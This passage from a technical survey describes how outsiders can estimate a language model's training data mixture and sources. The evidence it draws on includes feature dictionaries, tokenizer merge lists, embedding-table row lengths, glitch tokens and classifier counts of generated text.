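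*Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a similar release from Alibaba, with dictionaries for every layer of seven models in the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. The Qwen team sampled the dictionaries' training text from "in-house pretraining data" but doesn't say whether the sample kept the original proportions. In one experiment, the team used 26 model checkpoints that differed in training steps and "data mixture ratios". Alibaba evidently tests different mixtures, but the team doesn't report the ratios.

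Neuronpedia's *Qwen Scope* is a searchable online catalog of features from one of these models. The catalog's builders had to choose text for its examples, which may not come from the sample that Alibaba's Qwen team used to train the dictionaries.

### Dictionaries made by outsiders

A developer can train a dictionary on its own secret training text. Outsiders can only use text they can obtain, so their releases can't leak the secret text in the same way. For example, He et al., from Fudan University and two other institutions in Shanghai, trained 256 dictionaries for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on SlimPajama, a public dataset. They kept the dataset's proportions of web pages, code, books, scientific papers and Stack Exchange posts.

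*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another set of dictionaries for Qwen3 models, built using FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. Most of the researchers work at Alibaba, but in a different unit from the Qwen team. A reader who went by the company name might mistake features shaped by FineWeb-Edu for evidence about Qwen's training data.

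Comparing the two sets of Qwen dictionaries could be useful. FineWeb-Edu is an English dataset, so features for Chinese that appear only in *Qwen-Scope* would probably reflect the difference in the text used to train the dictionaries. However, *Qwen-Scope* mostly covers models before chat training, while the other set covers chat models and uses a different type of autoencoder. A clean comparison would require training both kinds of dictionary on the same version of the model.

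Some releases include neither the training text nor example passages. *REINS-SAE*, a set of dictionaries for Qwen3.5, contains only weights. The table compares the main releases.

| Release | Who trained the dictionaries | Dictionaries' training text | What outsiders can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Anthropic | Probably internal; similar to parts of the pretraining data | Catalog with examples from public datasets |
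| GPT-4 | OpenAI | Proprietary | Viewer; no source given for the examples in the announcement |
| Gemma Scope | Google | Gemma 1's pretraining distribution | Weights |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Google | Gemma 3's pretraining distribution, plus conversations for chat models | Weights |
| Qwen-Scope | Alibaba's Qwen team | In-house pretraining data | Weights and an online catalog |
| Llama Scope | Researchers in Shanghai | SlimPajama | Weights |
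| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Another Alibaba unit | FineWeb-Edu | Weights, once released |

### What a dictionary's weights could give away

The weights in the Google and Alibaba releases may reveal more than any example text does. The argument below does not come from a published study, and nobody appears to have tested it.

It relies on the offset $c$ that the decoder adds to every reconstruction. The sparsity penalty doesn't depend on $c$, so training adjusts it only to reduce the reconstruction error. If the errors had a nonzero average, shifting $c$ by that average would make the reconstructions better. In a fully trained dictionary, the average error over the dictionary's training text must therefore be zero:

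$$\mathbb{E}\left[x - \hat{x}\right] = 0$$

Suppose the text is a mixture of languages, with a share $q_k$ for language $k$, and let $r_k$ be the average of $x - \hat{x}$ on text in that language. The condition becomes

$$\sum_k q_k\, r_k = 0$$

Anyone with the weights of the model and the dictionary can estimate each $r_k$ by running public text in that language through both. They can then look for shares that satisfy the equation, are not negative and add up to 1. With only two languages, $a$ and $b$, the average errors must point in opposite directions, and

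$$\frac{q_a}{q_b} = \frac{|r_b|}{|r_a|}$$

The language with the larger share of the training mixture has the smaller average error, because training gave it more weight. If the average error were nine times as long on Icelandic text as on English text, the mixture would be 90% English and 10% Icelandic.

Real dictionaries would give a less exact answer. Researchers stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, and the average errors may be too small to measure accurately. The public Icelandic text would have to resemble the developer's. The calculation would also have to include every large source in the mixture, because code and scientific papers could distort an estimate that considered only languages.

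Llama Scope would be a good test of the method because its features were trained on SlimPajama, whose source proportions are public. Llama Scope's rule for activating features was changed after training, so a tester would first need to restore the original rule.

Researchers could also train their own dictionaries on mixtures that they control. Lieberum and colleagues report that a batch of 4,096 tokens took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips for a dictionary of about 131,000 features. At that speed, 8 billion tokens would take

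$$\frac{8 \times 10^9}{4{,}096} \times 0.045 \text{ seconds} \approx 24 \text{ hours}$$

This doesn't include the cost of producing the activations, which took up about 100 tebibytes for one location in Gemma 2 9B. A well-funded laboratory could afford the experiment, but it would be expensive for a hobbyist.

If the method worked, Gemma Scope 2 would be the most informative target. Google drew the dictionaries' training text from the distribution it used for Gemma 3, so an estimate of the dictionaries' training mixture would also be an estimate of the model's. For Qwen, the estimate would describe the sample Alibaba chose for training the dictionaries.

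### Circuit studies and familiar names

The best-known circuit study of a commercial model is Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, published in March 2025. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, Chinese and French, and found that all three prompts activate the same features for smallness and opposites, along with features that track the language of the prompt.

Anthropic's finding confirms that Haiku learned all three languages and connects them. Anyone who talks to the model can already see that it speaks French, and the finding doesn't help estimate how much French was in the training text.

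A more promising lead in the same study is a set of features that make Haiku decline to answer questions about people. These features are active by default, and other features suppress them when a name is familiar. Haiku answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers invented, it responds that it can't find such a person.

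A model can recognize a name without knowing much about the person. When the researchers asked Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he didn't write. They suggest that recognizing his name suppressed the model's features for declining to answer, even though it couldn't recall any of his papers. A feature for familiar names might therefore show that a model encountered someone's name in training, even when its answers about that person are wrong.

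This suggests a test of exposure. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether a developer trained a model on a newspaper's paid archive. They would collect a set $S$ of names that appear often in the archive and almost nowhere else, and a comparison set $C$ of similar names that the model can't have encountered. If $a(n)$ is the activation of the familiarity feature on name $n$, the quantity of interest is

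$$T = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{n \in S} a(n) \;-\; \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{n \in C} a(n)$$

A value well above zero would suggest that the archive's names were in the model's training data. The comparison names would need to match the archive's in language, style, and how common their parts are, since a name like "Michael Smith" may register as familiar whoever it refers to.

Suitable names are hard to find. A person whom a newspaper mentions hundreds of times usually appears on public web pages too, so the model could have learned the name there. A name that the newspaper mentions only once may have no detectable effect on the feature. The test would therefore work best for large specialized archives, such as local court records, that repeatedly mention people who rarely appear elsewhere, and it would work poorly for single documents.

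Using the names a model recognizes to infer its training data would require calibration. Anthropic's study doesn't report how often the familiar names occurred in Claude's training text, so it is unclear how many mentions make a name familiar. Researchers could measure this on an open model with searchable training data before applying the test to a model whose data are secret. Only Anthropic can measure features inside Claude. Outsiders could look for similar features in Gemma or Qwen, or ask a chatbot about the names and record when it declines to answer.

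Developers also report feature analyses in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used features to study whether the model could tell tests from real use. Features related to fake or suspicious content became more active during fine-tuning, but the analysis doesn't identify which data strengthened them. The card's description of the training data is more informative. It mentions non-public data from third parties, data from users who had agreed to share it, and synthetic data that Anthropic generated.

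### Evidence on the five targets

**Language mix.** These releases show that models learned particular languages but don't give each language's share of the training data. The Qwen team tested for features of toxic text in 13 languages, including Amharic and Tatar, with 5,000 examples in each. The most relevant features overlapped more between European languages than between distant ones, and features found using English also worked in many other languages. Because the team chose equal amounts of text for each language, these results can't show how much of each Alibaba used for training.

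*Qwen-Scope* also describes one feature for Chinese and another for classical Chinese. The second has index 36,398, so its dictionary must be one with at least 65,536 features. If the frequency threshold in the Sonnet study applied here, classical Chinese would need to account for roughly one token in 65,000 to get its own feature, or fewer in a larger dictionary. That much classical Chinese is unsurprising in a Chinese developer's data.

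Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature that responds to mistakes in Python, C and Scheme but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. Another responds to functions that add numbers, including those that do so by calling another function. Sonnet must have learned a good deal about programming to represent code this way, but neither feature shows whether code made up 5% or 30% of its training text. None of the releases gives this figure for a commercial model.

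**Licensed or proprietary corpora.** No feature or example passage described in these releases identifies a licensed collection. Anthropic's system card comes closest, mentioning third-party data without naming the third parties.

**Synthetic data.** The label of one Sonnet feature describes AI systems that answer follow-up questions, admit mistakes, challenge premises and reject inappropriate requests. OpenAI listed the same four abilities, in the same order, when it announced ChatGPT in November 2022. The Pile dates from 2020, so the text behind this label must have come from a newer source, such as later Common Crawl pages. The feature suggests that Sonnet had learned about ChatGPT, which is unsurprising for a model released in March 2024. It doesn't show that Anthropic trained Sonnet on ChatGPT's answers, because journalists and bloggers widely copied OpenAI's description.

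The Sonnet paper contains one possible trace of a memorized document. When Templeton and colleagues strengthened the feature for code errors on a program with no errors, the model produced an error message that included a real person's name. Error messages often contain file paths with usernames, so Sonnet may have reproduced part of a message from its training text. Or it may have put together a plausible name that happens to belong to someone. The researchers removed the name before publication, so outsiders can't search for a matching document.

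## What tokenizers and embedding tables reveal

To run an open model, people need its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and its embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers. Developers therefore publish both with the weights, whereas a feature catalog is optional. Many also publish the tokenizers of closed models so that customers can estimate what a request will cost. Developers make a tokenizer by running an algorithm over a large sample of text, and the tokenizer preserves a detailed record of how common different strings were in that sample.

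### How merges record frequencies

Most language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE). The algorithm splits its training text into words, and the words into bytes, which for English are single letters. It counts every pair of neighbors and joins the most frequent pair into a new token wherever it occurs. It repeats these two steps until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer wants. Each join is called a merge, and the tokenizer includes the full list of merges in order.

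Suppose a tokenizer's training text was a mixture of English and Python in which three pairs occurred at these invented rates:

| Pair | Per 1,000 pairs of English | Per 1,000 pairs of Python |
|---|---|---|
| "t" and "h" | 30 | 10 |
| Two spaces | 0 | 50 |
| "i" and "n" | 20 | 15 |

Let $p$ be the share of Python. In the whole text, "th" has a rate of $30 - 20p$, the double space $50p$ and "in" $20 - 5p$. If the first merge is "th", then

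$$30 - 20p \ge 50p, \quad\text{so}\quad p \le 43\%$$

If the second merge is the double space, it must have been more common than "in":

$$50p \ge 20 - 5p, \quad\text{so}\quad p \ge 36\%$$

Two merges narrow the share of Python to between 36% and 43%. If the double space had been merged first, the share would have been at least 43%. Real tokenizers have tens of thousands of merges, and at each step the merged pair was more common than every alternative.

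### Solving for the mixture

Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, turned this idea into a method. It requires the merge list and a sample of text from each category, such as each language. Let $\alpha_i$ be the unknown share of category $i$. Apply the first $t-1$ merges to the samples, and let $c_{i,p}^{(t)}$ be the frequency of pair $p$ in category $i$ at that point. If the tokenizer's next merge is $m^{(t)}$, then

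$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, c_{i,m^{(t)}}^{(t)} \;\ge\; \sum_i \alpha_i\, c_{i,p}^{(t)} \quad\text{for every other pair } p$$

The samples are not the text that the developer used, so no set of shares is likely to satisfy all these inequalities exactly. The researchers therefore add a nonnegative allowance $v^{(t)}$ for each merge and $v_p$ for each pair:

$$v^{(t)} + v_p + \sum_i \alpha_i\, c_{i,m^{(t)}}^{(t)} \;\ge\; \sum_i \alpha_i\, c_{i,p}^{(t)}$$

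They then find the shares that minimize the sum of all the allowances by solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem. The full program can have tens of billions of inequalities, so they start with a few and add only those that the current solution violates. Solving it for a commercial tokenizer can take up to a day.

To test the method, they trained 100 tokenizers on known mixtures for each setting and compared the method with two simpler ones. The first infers a category's share of the training data from how compactly the tokenizer encodes text in that category. The second assigns each token to the category where it is most common, then counts the tokens in each category. The table shows the results for mixtures of five categories, converted to typical errors in percentage points.

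| Method | Natural languages | Programming languages | Types of English text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Encoding efficiency | 10 | 5 | 14 |
| Counting tokens | 9 | 11 | 15 |
| Merge list | 0.02 | 0.06 | 1.3 |

Counting tokens, which resembles counting the features in a catalog, was off by about 9 points on languages. Using the merge list is far more accurate because it also records the order in which the tokens formed. A sparse autoencoder learns all its features together, so its dictionary has no comparable record.

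The types of English text, such as books and web pages, were harder to separate because they share most of their vocabulary. Errors also grow when the samples differ from the developer's text. When Hayase and colleagues trained tokenizers on web pages in ten languages but took their samples from Wikipedia, the typical error rose from about 0.015 to 1.7 points. Leaving some languages out of the analysis also made the estimates worse, though they remained much better than random guesses.

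### Estimates for commercial tokenizers

Hayase and colleagues then applied the method to tokenizers whose training text is partly or wholly secret. Shares are measured in bytes, and a few come from subtracting the other categories from 100%.

| Tokenizer | English | Other languages | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, reused for GPT-3 | 99.1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| GPT-3.5, reused for GPT-4 | 34.2% | 3.2% | 62.6% |
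| Claude 1 and 2 | 38.8% | 3.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma | 45.7% | 28.4% | 25.9% |
| GPT-NeoX, an open model | 82.1% | 2.7% | 15.2% |

The training data for GPT-4o's tokenizer is an estimated 39.0% non-English text, with 68 languages at 0.1% or more. French has the largest non-English share at 2.9%, followed by Russian and Spanish at 2.8% each. OpenAI leaves figures of this kind out of its official data statements.

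Some of the estimates agree with what developers have said. OpenAI filtered GPT-2's training text to keep only English, and the developers of GPT-NeoX trained its tokenizer on the Pile, whose makeup is broadly consistent with the estimate. But the controlled tests used samples that closely matched the tokenizers' training text, so the estimates for commercial tokenizers are probably not accurate to the decimal places given. The Gemma tokenizer also starts from characters instead of bytes, and in a test with ten languages, the typical error for such tokenizers was about 0.9 points.

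### Whose training text it is

The method recovers the mixture used to train the tokenizer, which may differ from the one used to train the model. Meta reported that the first Llama model's training data was 4.5% books and 82% web text from two collections. Hayase and colleagues estimate that the tokenizer's training data was 23.1% books and 11.3% English web text. They suggest that Meta trained the tokenizer on a different mixture, with more books. Estimation error could explain some of the gap, since types of English text are the hardest categories to separate, but errors in the controlled tests were far smaller.

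A reused tokenizer can be entirely unrelated to a model's training data. OLMo's developers took their tokenizer from GPT-NeoX, so its merge list contains no information about OLMo's data. Meta built the Llama 3 tokenizer by adding about 28,000 merges to GPT-3.5's 100,000. Hayase and colleagues estimate that the text used to learn the added merges was 48.5% non-English and 30.2% code, but Meta had reported that only a little over 5% of the model's training data was non-English. Meta evidently chose the new merges to fill gaps in the old vocabulary, so inferring the model's data mixture from them would overestimate its non-English share almost tenfold.

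A tokenizer can also be much older than the model that uses it. OpenAI released the GPT-4o tokenizer in May 2024 and used essentially the same vocabulary for GPT-5 and gpt-oss in August 2025. The 39% estimate is therefore evidence about OpenAI's plans before GPT-4o and only weak evidence about the later models' data.

### From mixtures to single websites

Later researchers have used tokenizers to look for individual sources. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, Tong, Du and colleagues (2025) trained tokenizers on half of 4,133 websites and tried to tell which sites they had included. Their best method compared the vocabulary with those of 96 tokenizers they had trained with and without each site. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, it ranked a randomly chosen included site above an excluded one 77% of the time, rising to 88% for the largest sites.

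Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, raised the overall figure to 87.5% by giving more weight to rare tokens. They assume that a string becomes a token if it occurs often enough, much as a concept seems to need a minimum frequency to get a feature. If the threshold is 1,000 occurrences, and a string occurs 400 times on the site in question and 700 times in the rest of the text, it will become a token only if the developer included the site. A common word would become a token either way, so its presence in the tokenizer isn't evidence that the site was included.

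At a 1% false alarm rate, Jain and colleagues' method found 37% of the included sites. That is better than chance but not enough to settle a dispute over one site. Both groups assume that the investigator knows how the developer trained the tokenizer and can sample similar text. Neither could check its method against a commercial tokenizer's secret training data.

Occasionally a token can be traced to a single document. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) traced several tokens about Swiss German dialects in StarCoder2, an open model for code, to one file of solutions to a word game. They could identify the file only because the developers had published the tokenizer's training text. A feature dictionary is unlikely to preserve such a trace, because its frequency threshold is too high.

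### Possible defenses

A developer could try to hide the merge order by shuffling the merges at random, but this changes how the tokenizer splits words, which harms the model. When Sawada and Goyal (2025) shuffled the merges for Alibaba's Qwen-2-7B-Instruct in *Train It and Forget It*, a score for how closely the model's writing resembles human text fell from 0.904 to 0.245.

They also found a better option: splitting text without a merge list. One rule takes the longest token that matches the start of a word, then repeats the process on what remains. Using this rule had little effect on the model's performance, even though Alibaba had trained the model with the usual merges. A developer could therefore publish the vocabulary and keep the merge list private.

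Withholding the merge list works only if the developer also scrambles the token numbers and rearranges the embedding table to match. BPE normally numbers tokens in the order it creates them, and Hayase and colleagues point out that anyone can rebuild the merge list from a vocabulary in that order. Scrambling the numbers is easy for a new model, but the merge lists of earlier models are already public.

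Hiding the order would not protect individual sources, because the evidence for them is which tokens the vocabulary contains. Jain and colleagues tested a defense that deletes tokens occurring fewer than 64 times in the tokenizer's training text. An attacker who knew about the defense still ranked an included site above an excluded one 76% of the time. Stronger pruning reduced this to about 59%, but removed roughly 115,000 of the 200,000 tokens.

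### What the embedding table adds

An embedding table has one row of numbers for each token. Unlike the tokenizer, it comes from training the model itself, so it can show which tokens the model actually saw. If a token never appears in the model's training text, its row in the input table may change only through weight decay, a common technique that shrinks weights slightly at every step. After $T$ steps with learning rate $\eta$ and decay strength $\lambda$, a row that started as $e_0$ becomes

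$$e_T = (1 - \eta\lambda)^T\, e_0$$

With $\eta = 0.0003$, $\lambda = 0.1$ and 100,000 steps, the row shrinks to about 5% of its original length. Rows for tokens common in the training data keep receiving other updates and usually end up longer.

Land and Bartolo checked this on a version of OLMo whose token counts they could obtain. The length of a token's row correlated strongly with its frequency in training, from tokens that never occurred to the most common ones. But the relationship depends on how the model was trained. Row length is a poor guide for an earlier version of OLMo because its developers used no weight decay on the embeddings. In Pythia, weight decay affects only the rows in use, so unused rows do not shrink to zero. Some models use one table for both input and output, so every row changes at every step.

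Tokens that appear rarely or never in a model's training data often become glitch tokens, which make the model respond strangely. The best known is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username in GPT-2's tokenizer. Glitch tokens are most common when the tokenizer and the model were trained on different text. Among the roughly 1,000 most suspicious tokens in each model, Land and Bartolo confirmed 10 as undertrained in GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer and model were both trained on the Pile, and 178 in OLMo, which has the same tokenizer but different training data.

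The embedding table could help correct the main weakness of merge-list estimates. If the merge list implies a substantial share of French but the model's embedding rows for French tokens are unusually short, the developer probably used a smaller share of French to train the model than to train the tokenizer. Land and Bartolo looked for faulty tokens and did not try to estimate language shares this way.

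Strange behavior alone is weaker evidence. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can repeat a token, spell it and count its characters, and calls it a glitch token if the model fails at least one of these tests. By that standard, 17% of Llama 3.1 8B's vocabulary and 12% of Qwen3.8-27B's are glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo's stricter test typically finds 0.1% to 1%. A model can fail to count the letters in a word it has seen many times, so most of the tokens that *GlitchPatch* counts were probably in the training data.

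### Spam phrases in gpt-oss

The GPT-4o tokenizer contains many phrases from Chinese spam. In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had experts label its Chinese tokens of three or more characters, and the experts classed 773 of them (46.6%) as pornography, gambling or other junk. GPT-4's older vocabulary had no such tokens. These phrases must have been common in the tokenizer's training text, but we can't tell from the tokens whether OpenAI later trained its models on them.

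An online analysis from September 2025 addressed that question using the embedding table of gpt-oss. About 936 rows were very short, with lengths around 2. Almost all belonged to reserved tokens or to bytes that rarely or never occur in ordinary text, which fits the weight-decay explanation. The longest rows, with lengths above 240, included those for "accordingly" and "code". Many rows for Chinese spam were also long, at around 200, as were rows for Abkhaz words and Thai phrases about football.

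In the analysis, five models, three from the GPT-5 family and the two gpt-oss models, each had four attempts to translate each of the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest rows and name its language. GPT-5 was right every time on 18 tokens and wrong every time on 19. All five models recognized the name of a Chinese military website every time and a phrase about watching explicit videos for free at least some of the time. Claude 4, which has a different tokenizer, always answered correctly, so the phrases themselves could be translated.

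If a model recognizes a token, that is good evidence that the token occurred in its training data, because a model receives each token as a number and can't work out the Chinese characters behind it unless training has taught it what the token means. The analysis used an open model with the same tokenizer to choose what to ask GPT-5, which allowed it to reach a conclusion about GPT-5 even though that model's weights are secret.

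The evidence on row length is less clear. Row length depends on how often a token occurs, but also on the starting values, the learning rate, the contexts in which the token appears and how the developer applies weight decay. The weights of gpt-oss show whether it uses separate input and output tables, but not which decay rule OpenAI used. Weight decay doesn't explain why rare spam phrases would have longer rows than ordinary words. Because the test covered only Chinese tokens with long rows, it can't show that models recognize those tokens more often than ones with short rows.

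A failure to translate is also hard to interpret. The analysis treats unrecognized tokens as unlikely to have been in the training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that the phrases occurred in pretraining mainly next to other spam, so the model learned which phrases appear together but not what they mean. In their tests, GPT-4o could explain 43.7% of the junk tokens and 88.0% of normal Chinese tokens. In mC4, a public web collection, they found an ordinary news page with gambling phrases repeated at its top and bottom, so spam can enter a dataset even if the developer includes no gambling sites.

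The source of the recognized phrases is uncertain too. Tokens that the models translated more often also tended to have more search results on GitHub (rank correlation 0.448). GitHub hosts some spam, but also blocklists that programmers use to filter out such phrases, so OpenAI could have trained its models on the phrases without using any pages from adult sites. Alternatively, the correlation may arise only because phrases that are common on GitHub are common across the web.

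Zhang and colleagues tried to estimate how much of this material OpenAI had used. Because BPE creates common tokens earlier, they fitted a curve relating a token's number to its frequency in public datasets. On mC4, the method estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese text was junk, compared with a true figure of 2.14%. For GPT-4o, they estimated that pages related to one adult-film performer made up about 0.5% of the Chinese training data. When they mixed such pages into the Pile at that rate and trained a new tokenizer, the performer's name became token 181,497, close to its number in GPT-4o's tokenizer, 185,946. The match supports the estimate only if the rest of OpenAI's text resembled the Pile. Even then, the estimate describes the text used to train the tokenizer, which may differ from the text used to train the model.

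### Compared with a feature dictionary

An outsider can study an open model's tokenizer and embedding table as soon as the developer releases the model, and the tokenizer is sometimes available earlier. OpenAI published the vocabulary behind gpt-oss more than a year before it released the weights. A feature dictionary comes later, if at all, and reflects the text used to train the dictionary as well as the model's training data, whereas the rows of an embedding table depend only on the model's own training.

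A feature dictionary would have to improve on merge-list estimates of language and code shares, which researchers have tested against known mixtures. It is most likely to do so for models that reuse an old or borrowed tokenizer, because the merge list is then out of date or irrelevant. A dictionary can also represent ideas that span many words and have no single token, such as Qwen's alignment with party narratives.

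Outsiders have neither the tokenizer nor the embedding table for newer Claude models. Anthropic published the tokenizer for Claude 1 and 2 but has kept Claude 3's private, and its Sonnet catalog uses a simplified tokenizer instead.

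## Estimating the data mixture from generated text or from weights

A borrowed tokenizer carries no information about the model that uses it, so an observer has to estimate the data mixture from products of the model's own training, such as its generated text or its weights. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) call this task inverse data mixing in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* and list it as an exploratory research direction.

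### Sampling, classifying and correcting

A model learns to imitate its training text. If a tenth of that text was code, about a tenth of what the model writes without guidance should be code. An observer could generate thousands of passages, sort them by type with a classifier and count the results. The counts will be inaccurate because every classifier confuses some types of text with others. *LLMSurgeon* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measures this confusion and corrects for it.

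They start with a fixed list of domains, such as web pages, code and books, and train a small classifier on 5,000 reference documents from each. The classifier gives each passage a probability for every domain. They then run it on other documents whose domains they know and record the results in a confusion matrix $C$, where $C_{ij}$ is the average probability the classifier gives to domain $j$ for text from domain $i$.

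They then sample text from the target model with neutral prompts, which are meant not to push it towards any subject or style, and average the classifier's outputs into a vector $\bar p$. If $\pi$ is the true mixture of the generated text, then

$$\bar p \approx C^{\top}\pi$$

Since they know $\bar p$ and $C$, they can look for the mixture that fits best:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi}\; \left|C^{\top}\pi - \bar p\right|^2$$

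where the shares in $\pi$ can't be negative and must add up to 1.

Suppose that a model writes 90% web text and 10% code, and that the classifier misreads 10% of web text as code and 20% of code as web text. The observed share of web text is

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.83$$

The raw count is therefore 83/17, which overstates the code by 7 points. To undo this, let $w$ be the true share of web text. The observed share is $0.9w + 0.2(1-w) = 0.2 + 0.7w$, so

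$$w = \frac{0.83 - 0.2}{0.7} = 0.9$$

Dividing by 0.7 also enlarges any error in the observed share. If chance variation in the samples raised the observed share from 83% to 84%, the estimate would rise from 90% to 91.4%. The problem is worse for domains that look alike. If the classifier misread 45% of each domain as the other, the divisor would be 0.1, and a one-point error in the observed share would become a ten-point error in the estimate.

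Luo and colleagues encountered this problem with C4, a public dataset filtered from Common Crawl. When they treated C4 and Common Crawl as separate domains, their accuracy on Meta's LLaMA-1 7B fell from 95% to 42%. They merge the two in their main results.

### How accurate the estimates are

The researchers tested the method on eight open models with documented mixtures. Their main score is overlap accuracy. If $\alpha_k$ is the documented share of domain $k$, the score is

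$$1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |\alpha_k - \hat\pi_k|$$

| Models | Domains | Overlap accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 7B and 65B | 6 | 95.1% and 94.3% |
| OLMo-1B | 6 | 94.5% |
| Amber | 6 | 78.9% |
| Three models trained on the Pile | 17 | 61.9% to 66.0% |
| StarCoder, a model for code | 87 programming languages | 30.4% |

Most of the accuracy comes from the classifier. Without the correction, the scores were 92.8% for OLMo-1B and 93.4% for LLaMA-1 7B. The correction added less than two points for each and about four for StarCoder.

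The high scores with six domains are also less impressive than they look, because the documented mixtures are so similar. A simple check, not from Luo and colleagues, is to guess without any sampling that every other model has the same mixture as OLMo-1B. The table compares this guess's overlap accuracy with LLMSurgeon's, and also gives the documented and estimated shares of code.

| Model | LLMSurgeon | Copying OLMo-1B's mixture | Documented code share | Estimated code share |
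|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 7B | 95.1% | 90.7% | 4.5% | 8.3% |
| Amber | 78.9% | 86.2% | 23.3% | 41.6% |
| OLMo-2 | 89.2% | 84.3% | 2.1% | 7.1% |
| OLMo-3 | 86.4% | 87.6% | 7.1% | 12.4% |

The guess does better for two of the four models. One of them is OLMo-3, which Luo and colleagues held out as a test, fixing all their choices before they looked at it. LLMSurgeon overestimated the code share of all four models by a factor of 1.8 to 3.4. Its estimate for OLMo-1B was much closer, at 12.9% against a documented 13.4%.

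The estimates are far too low for small sources. Papers from arXiv and posts from Stack Exchange each made up about 2.5% of LLaMA-1's training text, but the estimates for both were below 0.1%. An estimate near zero is therefore weak evidence that a developer left a source out.

LLMSurgeon does worse with finer lists of domains. For the models trained on the Pile, assuming 17 equal shares would score 52%, and LLMSurgeon improves on that by only 10 to 14 points. For StarCoder, it estimated 0% Java and 27% Python, when the documented shares were 13% and 9%.

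Luo and colleagues estimated the mixture by counting positive results from membership tests, which check whether individual documents were in the training data. This method was even less accurate, and most of its estimates scored about as well as assuming equal shares.

A secret mixture may be unlike any published one, so tests on unusual mixtures matter more than another test on a model trained mostly on web text. Luo and colleagues trained three small GPT-2 models on mixtures of their own. Their method scored 87.5% on a mixture of mostly web text, 75.6% on a balanced one and 50.2% on one that was 70% books.

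The method did better at tracking changes in a single component of the mixture. When toxic text replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of a GPT-2 model's training tokens, the estimates were 7.9%, 12.0% and 22.7%. All three are too high, but they rise with the true share. An observer might therefore learn more by comparing successive versions of a model than by estimating the data mixture of a single version.

None of these tests used natural languages as the domains, so the method's accuracy in estimating a model's language mix is unknown. The method also can't discover a source missing from the observer's list, such as an unsuspected licensed archive.

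### Does generated text resemble training text?

The correction relies on the classifier making the same mistakes on generated text as on real text. In the 90/10 example, if the model writes rather poor code and the classifier therefore mislabels 40% of it as web text instead of 20%, the observed share of web text becomes 85%. The inversion then gives an estimate of 93% web text, so the estimated share of code is 7% instead of 10%.

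Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, tested this assumption. They trained a classifier to tell apart three public datasets of web text, then applied it to text generated by three models, each trained on one of those datasets. The classifier was right on 89.76% of real passages and 89.15% of generated ones. The similar accuracy is good evidence for the assumption in base models (those without chat training), though it doesn't prove that the classifier makes the same mistakes on real and generated text.

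The same work shows why the choice of reference text matters. C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb all come from Common Crawl and were filtered similarly, yet a classifier identified the right dataset for 74.8% of passages, against 33.3% by chance. Differences in formatting, vocabulary and subject matter all helped distinguish them. For StarCoder and the Pile models, Luo and colleagues could train their classifiers on the datasets the developers had used. An observer of a commercial model would have to use public stand-ins instead, and the developer's own filtering could make its web text differ from the text in those stand-ins.

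A second assumption is that the model generates each kind of text in proportion to its share of the training data. LLMSurgeon estimates the mixture of the generated text, $\pi$, and even a perfect estimate of $\pi$ could differ from the training mixture $\alpha$. Mansour and Heckel tested this assumption on two models with 1.3 billion parameters, one trained on four sources from the SlimPajama dataset and the other on all seven. They prompted each model with one random token, generated 2,048 passages and counted how many the classifier assigned to each source. The resulting shares were close to the documented ones for most sources, though the classifier again labeled some Common Crawl text as C4. It assigned almost none of the four-source model's text to arXiv or Stack Exchange, which were not in that model's training data.

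Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Data Proportion Detection for Optimized Data Management for Large Language Models*, tried to calculate the training mixture from the generated one. They use a published formula, called a data mixing law, for how a model's average loss $L_i$ on domain $i$ depends on its training mixture:

$$L_i = c_i + k_i \exp\Big(\sum_j t_{ij}\,\alpha_j\Big)$$

The constants $c_i$, $k_i$ and $t_{ij}$ have to be fitted. Liang and colleagues then equate the share of generated text in domain $i$ with $\exp(-L_i)$, which lets them solve for the $\alpha_j$.

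That step is doubtful because a domain's share of the output is the sum of the probabilities of all its texts, whereas $\exp(-L_i)$ reflects the probability of a typical single text. A varied domain can make up much of a model's output even though each of its texts is very improbable.

The formula remains untested, because fitting its constants would require training many models. In their experiment, Liang and colleagues instead counted how many generated samples fell into each domain. They generated 100,000 samples from MAP-NEO 7B, an open model, prompting it with only the beginning-of-text token, and sorted them with a classifier that was more than 90% accurate on real documents. The estimated shares were right only for Common Crawl and code, which make up much of the training text. The researchers attribute the errors to messy samples and an imperfect classifier, and they did not correct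 for the classifier confusing one domain with another.

Document length could cause a further gap. Training mixtures count tokens, but an observer who starts each sample afresh is counting documents. Mansour and Heckel report average lengths of 477 tokens for C4 and 1,235 for another web dataset, DCLM-Baseline. If a developer used equal numbers of tokens from each, the share of documents from C4 would be

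$$\frac{1/477}{1/477 + 1/1235} \approx 72\%$$

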